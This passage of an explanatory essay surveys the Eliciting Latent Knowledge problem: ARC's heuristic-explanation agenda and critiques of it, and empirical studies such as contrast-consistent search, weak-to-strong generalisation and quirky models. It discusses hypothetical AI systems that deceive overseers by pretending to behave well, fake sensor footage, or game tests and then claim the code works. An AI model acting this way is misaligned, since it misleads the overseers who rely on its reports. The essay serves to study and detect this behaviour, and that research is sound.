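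In 2021, Christiano and colleagues presented ELK as a core difficulty in its own right. ARC's 2024 plan starts with explaining neural networks, and ARC hopes this will lead to a solution to ELK, among other things. ELK was still central to ARC's work, but the other parts of the plan no longer depended on it.

Little evidence supported the new foundation. ARC had tried estimating how likely rare outputs were in small language models, where its method did better than random sampling but no better than searching for inputs that produce the output. A reader of Hilton's overview compared the plan to Stephen Wolfram's hope of deriving all of physics from cellular automata. The reader thought ARC was asking good questions about independence but had given no strong reason to base such an ambitious plan on them.

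In a reply, ARC defended a mathematical approach, arguing that researchers who explain networks in human terms had rarely beaten simple baselines on practical tasks. ARC conceded that it had probably concentrated too much on one version of heuristic explanations.

### Matolcsi's doubts about finding explanations

Matolcsi left ARC because he had become sceptical of its plans, and he set out his objections in three posts in the spring of 2025. ARC supported him in writing the posts and recommended them to readers. In the first, *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, he puts the chance that the ambitious plan will work at about 0%, and says that people at ARC usually gave it 10–20%. He warns that he never fully understood Christiano's and Mark Xu's thinking. This limits how far readers can rely on his account, but it also suggests that the plan was hard to understand even for someone working inside a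 small organisation.

His greatest worry is about facts that have no explanation inside the network. GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because those words appeared together in its training data, and an algorithm that tried to explain why they did would have to draw on American history. So ARC has to let the algorithm accept some facts as given. But if the algorithm can also accept as given that a model behaves nicely whenever people ask it to, it will never detect that the model is only pretending.

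Drawing the line is hard because a model may know facts without knowing what explains them. Suppose it knows that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has never connected the two. If the algorithm is rewarded for finding deeper explanations, it may rediscover Newton's theory of gravity and run out of computation before it finds the deception. ARC's idea was to direct the search towards whatever mattered for safety, but Matolcsi thought ARC had no good plan for doing this.

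He also points out that people often explain things by someone's goals. A shopper expects food on the shelves because the staff are competent and it is their job to put it there, without needing to know how they buy and deliver it. An algorithm that reasons about a world full of people will need similar shortcuts. But "the AI is competent and wants the cameras to show a diamond" explains the footage equally well whether the AI guards the diamond or fakes the picture.

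Even in mathematics, some striking patterns may have no short explanation. ARC assumes that they all do, and calls this the no-coincidence principle. Matolcsi offers the Hadamard conjecture as a possible counterexample. According to the conjecture, for every multiple of 4 there is a square grid of 1s and −1s with that many rows, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect it to be true, but Matolcsi and his colleagues couldn't find a simple argument for it. ARC therefore has to believe either that the conjecture is false or that everyone has missed its explanation. Matolcsi calls this an awkward foundation for an alignment plan.

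### ARC's replies

In 2025, someone at ARC answered Matolcsi by arguing for the more limited goal of developing heuristic arguments far enough to apply them convincingly to neural networks. They thought this would probably be useful for something even if the exact plan for alignment changed. Matolcsi replied that ARC would still have to deal with facts learned from data. After thinking it over, the person at ARC agreed that any realistic use in alignment would involve such facts.

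In 2026, another reply from ARC, apparently by Christiano, gave a much more definite answer. ARC had once expected to accept some facts about computations as given, such as the value of a queen in chess. Now it wants to explain everything that happens inside a purely computational system. If a chess program is 96.2% less likely to win after losing its queen, ARC wants to predict that figure from how the program works, more accurately than it could by playing many games. Only facts about outside data, like the one about Obama, can go unexplained.

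The reply also drops the idea of directing the search towards particular questions, which removes the problem of the wasted search. For a network with a trillion parameters, ARC hopes to build one explanation of about the same size during training and use it to answer typical questions about the network. This requires a nearly complete account of what the network has learned, and the reply admits that this makes the plan look a lot more ambitious. Matolcsi answered that he was no longer close enough to the work to judge it.

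### Competing with random sampling

ARC's new confidence came from a narrower goal it adopted in 2025. In *Competing with sampling* (2025), one of its researchers explains that ARC wants to estimate a network's average output at least as well as it could by running the network on random inputs. If the output is 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise, its average is the probability of a catastrophe.

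The post gives a simple example of what an explanation could add. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance. Its probability is then 10⁻¹⁸, and estimating that through random tests alone would take about 10¹⁸ tests. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate the probability of each separately, with about three million tests in all.

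ARC states its hope as the matching sampling principle. Roughly, every network has an explanation no larger than the network itself, and an algorithm that reads this explanation can match the accuracy of sampling in the same amount of time. The algorithm also has to be "mechanistic", a word ARC hasn't fully defined, but which means that it can't assume the network behaves the same way on inputs it hasn't checked as on those it has. If a model passes 100 random tests, sampling suggests that it would pass nearly all the others. A mechanistic algorithm can't reach that conclusion unless it finds something in the network that would make the model pass them. This matters because a deceptive model would make sure to pass the tests.

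One of the first problems ARC solved under this rule concerns random cuts through a sphere. Each cut goes through the centre, and one half is kept. The task is to estimate how much of the sphere lies in every kept half. With two cuts, the angle between them determines the answer. If the kept halves face in directions 60° apart, they share a third of the sphere. With many cuts in many dimensions there is no such easy formula, so ARC's algorithm adds the cuts one at a time and updates a polynomial that approximates which points remain.

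The degree of the polynomial depends on the time available. In n dimensions, with enough time to test m random points, it is the largest whole number d for which nᵈ ≤ m. With 100 dimensions and 10,000 points, d is 2. If there are three cuts, the answer is 1/8 on average, and someone who tested 10,000 random points would typically be off by about 0.3 percentage points. ARC's algorithm must have a smaller squared error on average than this random sampling, without taking significantly longer. The researcher who describes it calls this a "somewhat toy problem", but ARC also adapted the method to several other problems in mathematics and computer science.

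ARC then turned to multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are simple neural networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) presents algorithms for networks with random weights, along with proofs and experiments. The algorithms mainly work by calculating statistics of the first layer's outputs, such as their averages and how they vary together, then using those to calculate the next layer's, and so on through the network. ARC also set up a public contest to improve the algorithms, with at least $100,000 in prizes for its later rounds.

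This is real progress on the problem ARC set itself, but a network with random weights hasn't learned anything, so it has no latent knowledge to elicit. To get from there to ELK, ARC would have to explain trained networks, find those explanations efficiently, and handle real-world data. By late 2025, its work on trained networks had only reached a very simple case, a two-layer network in which training changes just the second layer. And even a perfect estimate of how often a predictor will forecast a diamond doesn't show whether the diamond will be there.

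### Where this leaves ELK

Anomaly detection was supposed to handle that last step, but it is now a low priority for the Alignment Research Center (ARC). *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal account by one of ARC's researchers, describes the current plan. ARC would watch a model during training, note each piece of structure as it forms, use these notes to estimate how often the model will cause a catastrophe, and train the model to lower the estimate. The account lists anomaly detection as an optional ingredient, "mostly on the back burner". The researcher can't explain how it would work, doubts that anyone else at ARC can, and says that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

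The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has made less progress than it expected. *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* divided ARC's plan for ELK into defining an explanation, finding explanations, and checking whether a particular instance of a behaviour happens because of a particular explanation. ARC expected significant progress within six months and thought finding explanations was the step most likely to fail. It was more optimistic about the checking step, but that is the one that still has no clear mathematical statement.

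Christiano thinks it very likely that all computational behaviour has a good explanation, but he puts the chance that people can find explanations for neural networks efficiently enough at less than 50%. He says ARC has recently spent little time on using the causes of a behaviour to define a training goal, because its main difficulty will probably be finding explanations at all. If ARC fails, he thinks there is a significant chance that it will know within 6 to 12 months.

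None of this shows that a worst-case solution is impossible. A handful of people worked on the problem for a few years, changed direction twice, and are still working on an early step. The strongest negative evidence comes from cryptography. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn anything from its code beyond what it does. If a network's weights could be scrambled like this, studying the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case, so ARC wants to watch the training process instead, where the structure might be visible as it forms. Assuming the cryptographers are right, this argument rules out worst-case solutions that study only the finished network. Neither it nor Friedl and colleagues' impossibility result rules out the kind ARC is trying to build.

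Paul Christiano's arguments offer some support for the claim that ELK is hard. In 2022 he argued that where ARC's ideas for finding explanations fail, every other approach to ELK might fail too, because training couldn't find the direct translator even if people supplied all the right answers. He now describes the incomprehensibility of neural networks as the root of the alignment problem. If he is right, eliciting what a model knows is hard for the same reason as predicting when it will misbehave, and it would be a mistake to count the two as separate parts of alignment's difficulty.

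ARC's slow progress is much weaker evidence about whether ELK will be difficult in practice. In the same 2022 post, Christiano recommended that experimenters study anomaly detection instead of working on ELK directly, because existing models posed hard cases of anomaly detection but not of ELK.

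## Whether real systems resemble the predictor and the reporter

Christiano's remark in 2022 that existing models posed no hard cases of ELK leads to a broader doubt. ELK may be a problem about an imaginary machine. The doubt has several parts:

- ARC's researchers reason about a predictor with a tidy structure, called a Bayes net, and real neural networks are much messier.
- Today's leading AI systems write and act. They are not video forecasters with a question-answering part attached.
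- There may be no definite answer to what a network "knows".
- Ontology identification matters only if an AI's concepts differ from human ones, and a model that learns from human writing may pick up human concepts too.

### The tidy predictor

A Bayes net is a diagram of what depends on what. It might have variables for "the diamond is in the room" and "the camera shows a diamond", with an arrow from the first to the second. ARC's imagined predictor forecasts footage by filling in what the camera has shown so far and the actions under consideration. It then calculates the probability of each combination of values for the other variables, including those for the rest of the footage. Christiano and colleagues assume that people reason the same way but with a different net.

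In one of their examples, a robber will steal the diamond unless the SmartVault stops him, and it has a 1% chance of doing so. The planned actions repeatedly read one location in the computer's memory, which can corrupt the camera. The predictor accounts for this and puts the chance of tampering at 49%. A person who notices the repeated reading but doesn't know what it does puts the chance at 1%.

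Suppose the footage then shows a diamond. Using the predictor's probabilities, Bayes's rule gives about a 2% chance that the diamond is there. Using the person's probabilities, the chance is about 50%, because the person had thought tampering and a successful defence equally unlikely. The direct translator would report 2% and the human simulator 50%.

Christiano and colleagues agree that no trained network will work so neatly. A real one might use rules of thumb, switch between models for different situations, or deduce things step by step. They still consider the example fair because a counterexample only has to be possible, and a predictor could reason this way. This reply depends on accepting their worst-case standard, so someone who cares only about the networks companies will probably build has little reason to accept it.

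They also argue that it would be odd for a method to get honest answers from a messy network but not from a tidy Bayes net, since nothing about a Bayes net forces a reporter to lie. This is a reasonable presumption, but a method could succeed in practice because of a lucky feature of real networks. For example, training on human text might leave facts about the world in places that are easy to find. It would then not be odd for the method to work on language models and fail on a Bayes net with billions of unfamiliar variables. Dismissing the method for that failure requires the worst-case standard, under which a solution mustn't depend on luck.

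The rest of the defence consists of guesses about real networks. Christiano and colleagues think a messy predictor will probably do something like Bayesian inference some of the time, and they found similar counterexamples for the other simple predictors they considered. If anything, they expect messiness to make an honest reporter harder to train. But they concede in a footnote that messiness may change when training methods start to fail. A method that works on Bayes nets with up to a billion parameters might keep working on messy networks with up to a trillion, since most of a messy network's parameters don't belong to a single model of the world. They call these figures a caricature, but a delay of roughly that size would matter a great deal to a developer.

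The human simulator can arise without a Bayes net, wherever a system works out more than its overseers can and training rewards the answers they find convincing.

### Systems that already talk

The SmartVault is only ARC's running example. In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues state the problem for any network trained to lower a loss, including an agent that learns by acting and receiving rewards. Developers have to produce a version of the network that does the same job about as well, uses about as much computation, and can also answer questions. They fail if this version gives an answer it unambiguously knows is worse than another.

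For example, a company might train a coding agent by rewarding programs that pass a set of tests. The agent learns what the tests check and writes a program that passes them without doing what the customer wanted. If the agent chose that program because it could distinguish passing the tests from doing what the customer wanted, a solution to ELK would make it say no when the company asks whether the program works. The company doesn't need to attach a separate reporter, because the agent can already write the answer.

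People train such systems to talk by much the same method that ARC rejected for the reporter. Astral Codex Ten gives an early example of what can go wrong. When someone asked what happens if you break a mirror, an older language model replied that the mirror is broken, while a more advanced one predicted seven years of bad luck, presumably because it had become better at writing what people write. This error is mild because anyone can see it and train the model to avoid it, whereas ELK is about errors that the raters would mark as correct.

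Language models also make a human simulator easier to learn. The SmartVault's reporter might have to learn from scratch how people reason, but a model that predicts human writing has already learned a lot about it. Christiano and colleagues thought a reporter would almost inevitably reuse such knowledge if developers trained it together with the predictor. They set this case aside because a reporter could still learn how people reason even if it couldn't reuse the predictor's knowledge. The direct translator may also be easier to learn if the model has learned human concepts from the same text, so it is unclear which reporter benefits more.

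### When the plan comes from elsewhere

The lazy predictor that loses track of the real diamond comes from adamShimi's forum post *Is ELK enough?*, which is based on joint work with Alex Flint, John Wentworth and Rob Miles. Such a predictor causes trouble in systems like the SmartVault, where a separate planner chooses the actions. adamShimi claims that it would be efficient and accurate, which is enough under ARC's rules, but not that real predictors are likely to work this way.

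A commenter on the post described a single network with three small output parts, or heads, one that forecasts, one that chooses actions (the planner), and one that answers questions (the reporter). The heads share nearly all of the network's computation, so the reporter should be able to access whatever information the planner has. Developers could also feed the planner's activations into the reporter.

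adamShimi conceded the point, and came to see the post as a hardness result for overseers who have no access to the planner. The commenter, for their part, thought a separate planner was obviously doomed by the worst-case standard, because the planner knows why it chose a plan and the predictor doesn't. They compared this to plagiarism, which is easy to commit but hard to detect from the finished text.

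adamShimi complained that ARC's report doesn't say that the reporter needs access to the planner, but a footnote comes close. Christiano and colleagues write there that a more realistic planner would include learned models of its own, and that they would care about ELK for each of them.

Another commenter asked why the planner would deceive anyone if it picks the plan that the reporter rates best. The planner could do so without intending to. Suppose the best honest plan has a 97% chance of keeping the diamond, because robbers sometimes succeed, while a plan that feeds false data to every sensor is certain to produce good footage. If the predictor takes shortcuts and people ask only about the diamond, a blind search will choose the false data because it scores higher. The search contains no hidden knowledge of thefts to elicit, but the owner may still lose the diamond.

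An agent built on one language model is closer to the shared design, because the same network chooses actions and answers questions about them. But if the agent hands part of a job to another model and sees only the result, it may still lack access to the knowledge that model used.

### What counts as knowing

ARC lists seven informal signs of knowledge, and the most demanding ones concern causes. In the SmartVault, some feature of the predictor's computation must vary with whether the diamond is a fake, and this variation must be part of why the predictor's forecasts are good. For the plan in question, the forecast must also be more accurate than it would have been if the diamond were real.

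Other signs rule out confusing cases. For instance, the thing being asked about must have visible effects that people roughly understand, and the competing answers must be very different. Christiano and colleagues say that a case with all seven signs is compelling evidence against a method, though they don't claim that knowledge requires all of them. They leave unclear cases to human judgement and don't really expect a formal definition until someone solves the problem.

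In an online exchange about definitions, an ARC researcher said more simply that a model knows X only if it behaves differently depending on X and gets a lower loss by doing so. This excludes facts that the network contains but does not use, and it allows a model to know something without being aware that it does. The researcher said the uncertainty about what counts as knowing was the main way in which ELK is not well defined, but thought there were enough clear cases to work on. This uncertainty is a bigger problem for attempts to prove ELK impossible, because they often involve cases where it is unclear whether the model knows anything.

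Sometimes the human concept is unclear. Suppose an AI understands that viruses cause flu, while its overseers blame it on miasma, or bad air. Ten people fall ill after a party, and the overseers ask whether miasma was there. Christiano and colleagues would like the AI to say yes, because something real makes guests at the same party fall ill together, and the overseers call it miasma. If a terrorist had instead looked up the guests and poisoned them all, the AI should say no. But Christiano and colleagues wouldn't reject a method for answering wrongly about miasma, because the concept is too poor to support definite statements.

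The objection about definitions therefore has little force when the question is whether a diamond is missing, but more when it is something such as whether a plan leaves people in control of a company, because people disagree about what control requires.

Later work on explanations by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) might supply a definition of what it means for the predictor to know something. ARC suggested that an action could count as not stealing the diamond if the diamond keeps appearing on camera for the normal reason. Ramana Kumar objected that this seems to solve ELK by definition. If the predictor knows that the diamond is unsafe, he argued, the usual explanation can't also account for its forecast of a safe-looking diamond. Saying that the predictor knows something would then just mean that an explanation of its outputs starts from that fact. This is a fair objection to calling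 the problem solved. A definition that an algorithm could check would still be a large advance, but ARC doesn't have the algorithm.

The choice of definition also affects how hard translation could be. In the exchange about definitions, a critic argued that ELK would be intractable if the correct translation could be arbitrarily complex. The ARC researcher replied that the translator might grow without limit but stay small compared with the predictor. If it were always 0.1% as complex, for instance, developers could afford it at any size. The researcher saw some hope of a limit like this:

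complexity of translator ≤ complexity of predictor + a term for the human's concepts.

If a predictor contains only the knowledge it uses, the translator has to deal only with the parts of the predictor that affect its predictions. This would rule out what ARC's report calls the worst cases, in which the procedure for finding a human concept inside the network is more complex than the network itself.

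Training still might not find a translator, even one that is small relative to the predictor. For example, if a translator needs 0.1% as many parameters as the predictor, a predictor with a trillion parameters needs a translator with a billion. If a human simulator needs only 100 million parameters, however large the predictor becomes, a penalty on size will favour the simulator.

### Whether language models have beliefs

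Some philosophers argue that a language model can't know anything because it only predicts the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that this confuses the goal of training with the way a model achieves it. Evolution favoured people who left more descendants, yet people came to track the truth, at least about some things, as a by-product. A model could likewise track the truth because doing so helps it predict text.

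Herrmann and Levinstein don't claim that models do this. They propose that a representation inside a model is belief-like to the extent that it is accurate and coherent, works uniformly, and is used by the model. The last requirement is close to ARC's demand that knowledge affect what the model does.

Some researchers recommend looking for a model's beliefs inside the network, because the usual ways of measuring beliefs depend on rewards. An economist can ask a person for the probability x of some event, then pay 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it happens and 1 − x² if it doesn't. Someone who thinks the event is 70% likely earns the most on average by answering 0.7. A language model can't receive the money, and the offer may not influence its answers, but researchers can read its activations and change them to see how its behavior changes.

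*Are language models rational?* (2024) grants that models represent things and asks whether those representations are beliefs. A belief is defective if it is false, but other representations may have other standards. A representation that leads a model to write that broken mirrors bring bad luck may be a good guide to what people write. The two reporters differ in much the same way. A network can contain both an accurate account of the world and an accurate account of what people say about it.

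Experiments suggest that larger models at least give more consistent answers. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures lying, which requires establishing what each model believes, so it first checks whether the model's answers to related questions agree. Larger models passed these checks more often.

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked whether a single hidden number, interpreted as a degree of belief, can predict what a model says and does. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: deciding whether to test a patient for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and forecasting which condition of a social science experiment would score higher. For each case, they asked a model for 16 outputs, including probabilities, decisions and bets.

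These outputs should fit together. If missing a sick patient is twice as bad as a false alarm, a model should order a test whenever the disease is more than one-third likely. Smolin and Wilder allow for noise with a formula:

log-odds of acting = α + β × (log-odds of z − log-odds of τ).

In this formula, z is the inferred belief, τ is the threshold (one-third here), α is a general tendency to act, and β is how sharply behaviour changes around the threshold. For example, with α = 0 and β = 5, a model whose belief is 0.40 would order the test about 81% of the time, and one whose belief is 0.25 about 12%.

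Smolin and Wilder inferred z from some outputs and used it to predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order roughly 80–95% of the time and explained 60–90% of the variation. They were much worse for weaker models. Adding a second hidden number didn't detectably improve the predictions. The formula also predicted the most capable models' decisions well in areas and under kinds of instruction that the researchers hadn't used to fit it.

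This is good evidence against the view that we can't say anything definite about what a capable model believes. It also shows that behaviour is more informative than Herrmann and Levinstein expected. But a model with a consistent belief may know more than that belief reflects. A human simulator could base its probabilities, decisions and bets on what a person would think, and a single number would predict them all. Smolin and Wilder find that, for capable models, z mostly captures the information about the true outcome that the model uses in its outputs. Their test would not detect knowledge that never affects those outputs.

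They also found that a model's beliefs change meaningfully as it reasons. They tested this by letting a model reason for a while, splitting it into separate copies, and comparing the copies' beliefs. This complicates asking "the model" what it knows, because after an agent has spent an hour planning, a fresh copy of the same network may lack the relevant fact.

### How far AI concepts match human ones

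If a model's concepts are close to human ones, a direct translator could be simple. There is evidence of a match for some concepts. *The MASK Benchmark* cites evidence that a network trained on the board game Othello represents the board internally, and that some language models have structured representations of time and space. Herrmann and Levinstein cite similar evidence for colour.

However, researchers found these concepts by looking for them. This kind of search can show that a network represents a concept people already understand, but not how much of the network's computation depends on something else. Boards, places and dates also have a clear structure that any good predictor might need to represent, so they may be easier to recognise than whatever a model uses to judge a legal strategy or a drug.

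Christiano and colleagues saw some computations in the language models of 2021 that people could recognise and many that they couldn't. They thought the models might mostly use human concepts that researchers had yet to find. They also thought some of the models' thinking might be quite alien, and that models might become harder to understand as they overtook people. They were arguing about what could happen, and had not measured the mismatch between the models' concepts and human ones.

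One of their illustrations compares a future version of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts how proteins fold, with a model that can also explain why a protein folds as it does, which might cost far more to train. In another, an AI makes long-term forecasts using unfamiliar principles about how ideas spread through society, without representing what any individual wants. It could still predict what people would say, so training might more easily produce a reporter that simulates a human than one that translates those principles.

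Smolin and Wilder's results are only indirect evidence about whether real systems resemble the predictor and the reporter. A single degree of belief was enough to predict their models' answers, but they had chosen yes-or-no questions that people already understand. A model may go through steps nobody can follow before it turns its knowledge into a familiar probability.

Even if an AI's concepts match human ones on average, mismatches in important cases would still be a problem. If a single neuron represents whether there is a diamond in the room, researchers can read it directly or train a simple reporter to do so, although they have to make sure that the neuron doesn't represent whether a person would think there is one. If a human concept corresponds to a very complicated function of the whole network, the reporter could make up the structure that researchers hope to find. The match is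 probably best on subjects people write about a lot. It is likely to be worse for skills that exceed human ability and that the AI learns by trial and error, and those skills could produce the plans people are least able to check.

For systems that already answer in human language, the problem of honesty applies more clearly than the problem of translation, which ARC emphasizes. Friedl and colleagues' impossibility result implies that shared concepts alone don't guarantee honest answers. A coding agent may understand "passes the tests" and "does what the customer wanted" much as its overseers do, and still have learned from raters' rewards to say that the program works. Its developers have to make it use concepts it already has when they can't check the result. Ontology identification becomes important again if the agent has learned through millions of trials which designs succeed, but nothing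 in its network corresponds simply to the reasons a person would want to know.

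## Whether honesty learned on easy questions carries over to hard ones

Many optimists expect easy-to-hard generalisation, meaning that if developers train a system like the coding agent to answer honestly when people can check its answers, it will also answer honestly when they can't.

The method fails ARC's worst-case standard, but Christiano and colleagues call it "prima facie plausible" because putting the predictor's understanding into words may be the most natural way to answer questions. Finding out how often it works requires experiments.

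### What a test has to contain

An experiment is relevant to ELK only if it has a question the model can answer, a supervisor who can't, and an experimenter who knows the truth. The last two requirements conflict, since the experimenter could tell the supervisor the answer. Researchers get around this by deliberately limiting what the supervisor knows. For instance, they might have a lay person train a medical model and hold back a doctor's answers to grade the results.

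Even then, the direct translator and the human simulator may give the same answers. The model has read a lot of doctors' writing, so a reporter gets full marks whether it says what a doctor would believe or what the model itself has worked out. The experiment shows that the reporter did better than the lay person who trained it, but not what it would do if the doctor were wrong too. People who share ARC's worry can raise a similar objection to most of the results so far, though it is stronger against some than others.

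### Searching for truth without labels

Some of the earliest work tried to do without a supervisor altogether. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. They gave a language model each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and recorded its internal activations. They then trained a probe, which is a small classifier that reads a property from a model's activations. The probe gives the "Yes" version a probability p⁺ of being true and the "No" version a probability p⁻. Training looks for the probe with the lowest average value of

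[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second penalises uncertainty, because a probe that always answered 0.5 would otherwise have zero loss. If the probe gives 0.9 and 0.2, its loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If it gives 0.5 and 0.5, its loss is 0.25, and if it gives 1 and 0, its loss is zero. To stop the probe from just detecting the word "Yes", the researchers first subtracted the average activation of all the "Yes" versions from each of them, and did the same for the "No" versions.

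This formula doesn't use any correct answers. Across ten sets of questions, CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on the correct answers gave 83.7%. CCS also did well when each prompt began with wrongly answered questions meant to mislead the model. These prompts had little effect on most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy when asked directly fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

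Optimists could take this as a sign that models represent the truth separately from their outputs, in a form that is easy to find. But the formula doesn't determine which of the probe's two answers means "true", so the researchers scored it both ways and kept the better result.

The case for CCS depended mostly on truth being consistent in this way. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can achieve zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. Suppose half the questions end with the word "Banana". A probe that assigns 1 to "yes" and 0 to "no" for those questions, and the reverse for the others, has zero loss, as does a probe that is always correct. The property could also be whether a person would answer yes. A human simulator doesn't answer both yes and no to the same question, so the CCS loss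 can't penalise it.

The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training will find them, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews and looked for probes that would tell good reviews from bad ones. Accuracy fell to 50%, no better than chance, and many of the probes sorted the reviews perfectly by their last word. In another test, each prompt included a random opinion from an expert called Alice, and the probes tracked her opinion instead of the review. Farquhar and colleagues point out that these probes may only have been detecting whether the word Alice used matched the one at the end of the prompt.

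A third test looks more like ARC's story. In the examples at the start of each prompt, Alice sorted texts by topic. She always mislabeled texts about companies, because she disliked capitalism, but sorted the rest correctly. The model then had to sort a new text. Almost half the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, gave Alice's wrong answer on texts about companies, although they did well on other topics. Two simpler methods that also used no labels mostly gave the right answer.

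These prompts are contrived. One of them told the model that everyone agrees with Alice and copies her answers. A probe trained on correct answers worked well in all the experiments, so an optimist can reply that a few reliable labels will lead the probe to the right feature. Farquhar and colleagues answer that nobody can supply reliable labels when a model has knowledge that people lack. They expect more sophisticated searches to have the same problem, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what many different people believe. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) traces the weakness to the assumption that knowledge is the most prominent difference left between the two versions of a question after CCS removes the largest one, the word "Yes" or "No".

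### Weak supervisors and strong students

If labels are needed but people can supply only flawed ones, it matters what a capable model learns from flawed labels. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this at OpenAI by putting a small language model in the place of the human. The experiment had three steps:

1. Train the small model on correct answers, then have it label new questions. It makes many mistakes.
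2. Train a large model, the student, on those labels.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it can do. This is the ceiling.

The measure of success is the share of the performance gap recovered:

(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

Suppose the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 72% and the ceiling 80%. The student has recovered 12 of the 20 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, so the share is 0.6. The research group EleutherAI notes in its own work on the measure that a student that perfectly copied its supervisor, including the mistakes, would get 0.

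On 22 sets of language questions, a student based on GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its supervisor was a model about as capable as GPT-2. With the weakest supervisors and the largest student, it recovered about 25%. Adding a training term that rewards the student for confidence in its own answer, even when it differs from the supervisor's label, raised this to nearly 80%.

Results on other tasks were worse. On chess puzzles, students with the weakest supervisors recovered almost none of the performance gap, though training through a series of gradually larger models helped. When predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%. This task is the closest to ordinary training from human feedback, and Burns and colleagues concluded that such training will probably work poorly on superhuman models without further improvements.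 Even a perfect score on this task would show only that the student predicts people's preferences well.

The most encouraging finding for optimists is that larger students agreed with their supervisors' mistakes less often than smaller ones did. This is the opposite of the trend ARC worries about, in which the problem grows with the gap between a model and its overseers. Students did still copy some mistakes, and on the language questions, stopping the training at the best moment raised the share recovered by about 15 percentage points, although finding that moment requires the correct answers.

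The result may not hold for human supervisors. The student models in Burns and colleagues' experiments had never learned to predict small language models, whose errors are hard to copy, but future models will probably be very good at predicting people. The researchers call this difference "imitation saliency" and cite ARC's human simulator. They also warn about pretraining leakage. Many of their questions, such as simple science questions, have answers in the students' training text, so the truth may have been unusually easy to bring out.

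A theoretical paper, *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024), helps explain why the first difference matters. It finds that the student's gain over its supervisor roughly equals their misfit, which is how far the student fails to match the supervisor. A student that could match its human supervisors exactly would therefore gain nothing. The term that rewards confidence wouldn't necessarily help, because it strengthens whatever answer the student already leans towards, which could be the one a person would give.

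The share recovered can also hide failures on the cases ELK is about. In the example with 60%, 72% and 80%, the supervisor gets 40 questions in every 100 wrong. The student might correct 12 of these mistakes and copy the other 28. If the 28 included every question about tampering, a share of 0.6 would seem good, but the SmartVault's owner would still lose the diamond. People's mistakes about a tampered camera wouldn't be scattered at random, so an average could be a poor guide to them.

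Burns and colleagues partly addressed the second difference by repeating the experiment with image models. The student had trained only on unlabelled pictures, so it couldn't have already read the answers. It still did considerably better than the weaker network that supervised it. An optimist can take this as evidence that easy-to-hard generalisation doesn't depend on human text. But the student had no experience of how its supervisor made mistakes, so imitating them was again difficult.

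### Truth probes in new settings

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) deliberately made a model's answers differ from its knowledge. They trained eight language models separately on each of 12 sets of questions, producing 96 "quirky" models. A quirky model answers correctly when the name Alice appears in the prompt and makes a systematic mistake when the name Bob appears. In the addition task, for example, a model prompted with Bob's name accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so it labels 23 + 45 = 78 true and 23 + 45 = 68 false.

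The researchers then trained probes on prompts with Alice's name and tested them on prompts with Bob's. The probes mostly kept tracking the truth, although they could have learned to predict what the model was about to say, since in Alice's case that is also the truth. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between truthful and untruthful settings.

In their hardest test, Mallen and colleagues trained probes only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. They measured how often a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5. The best probe scored 0.79 on average. Probes that followed Bob's answers scored 0.53, and probes trained on the truth scored 0.87 on Alice's hard questions, so the best probe recovered about 75% of the gap between those two scores.

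This result supports the optimists more directly than CCS did, because the probe learned from easy, checkable questions and still worked on harder ones where the model's own answers were false. It also worked better on more capable models. An imperfect probe of this kind can still be useful, provided its mistakes differ from those of the model and its overseers.

However, how well the probes transfer depends partly on which layer they read. Probes that read the middle of the network usually followed the truth, while those that read later layers sometimes followed whatever the model was about to say. Mallen and colleagues suggest reading the earliest layer that works nearly as well as the best one on the training questions, a rule developers could apply without knowing the answers to any hard questions. Varied wording also weakened some probes. On Mistral 7B, one of the models tested, the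 share that CCS recovered fell from 67% to about zero when the questions came in many different styles, while the best supervised probe only slipped from 87% to 83%. CCS also did much worse when it could use all the unlabelled questions, including hard ones, although being able to use them was supposed to be its main advantage.

In OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments, probes trained on correct answers averaged 72% accuracy on some of the language questions when they read the original student model. After the student had trained on its supervisor's flawed labels, new probes averaged 78%. The flawed labels had made the correct answers easier to read from the student, even where the student didn't give them. But the probes had to be trained on correct answers, which the overseers of a superhuman model wouldn't have.

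Mallen and colleagues show that probes can separate the truth from what a model will say, but ELK requires separating it from what an overseer will believe. Bob is a poor stand-in for an overseer because he applies the same wrong rule to easy sums and hard ones, so correct labels on the easy sums are enough to distinguish the truth from his answers. ARC's human simulator would answer every easy question correctly and get only some of the hard ones wrong. The researchers had also recently trained the quirky models on Alice's correct answers, which may have made the truth easier for probes to find. Finally, the quirky models learned Bob's mistakes as a rule to follow, unlike models trained to keep a secret.

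### Letting the model label its own examples

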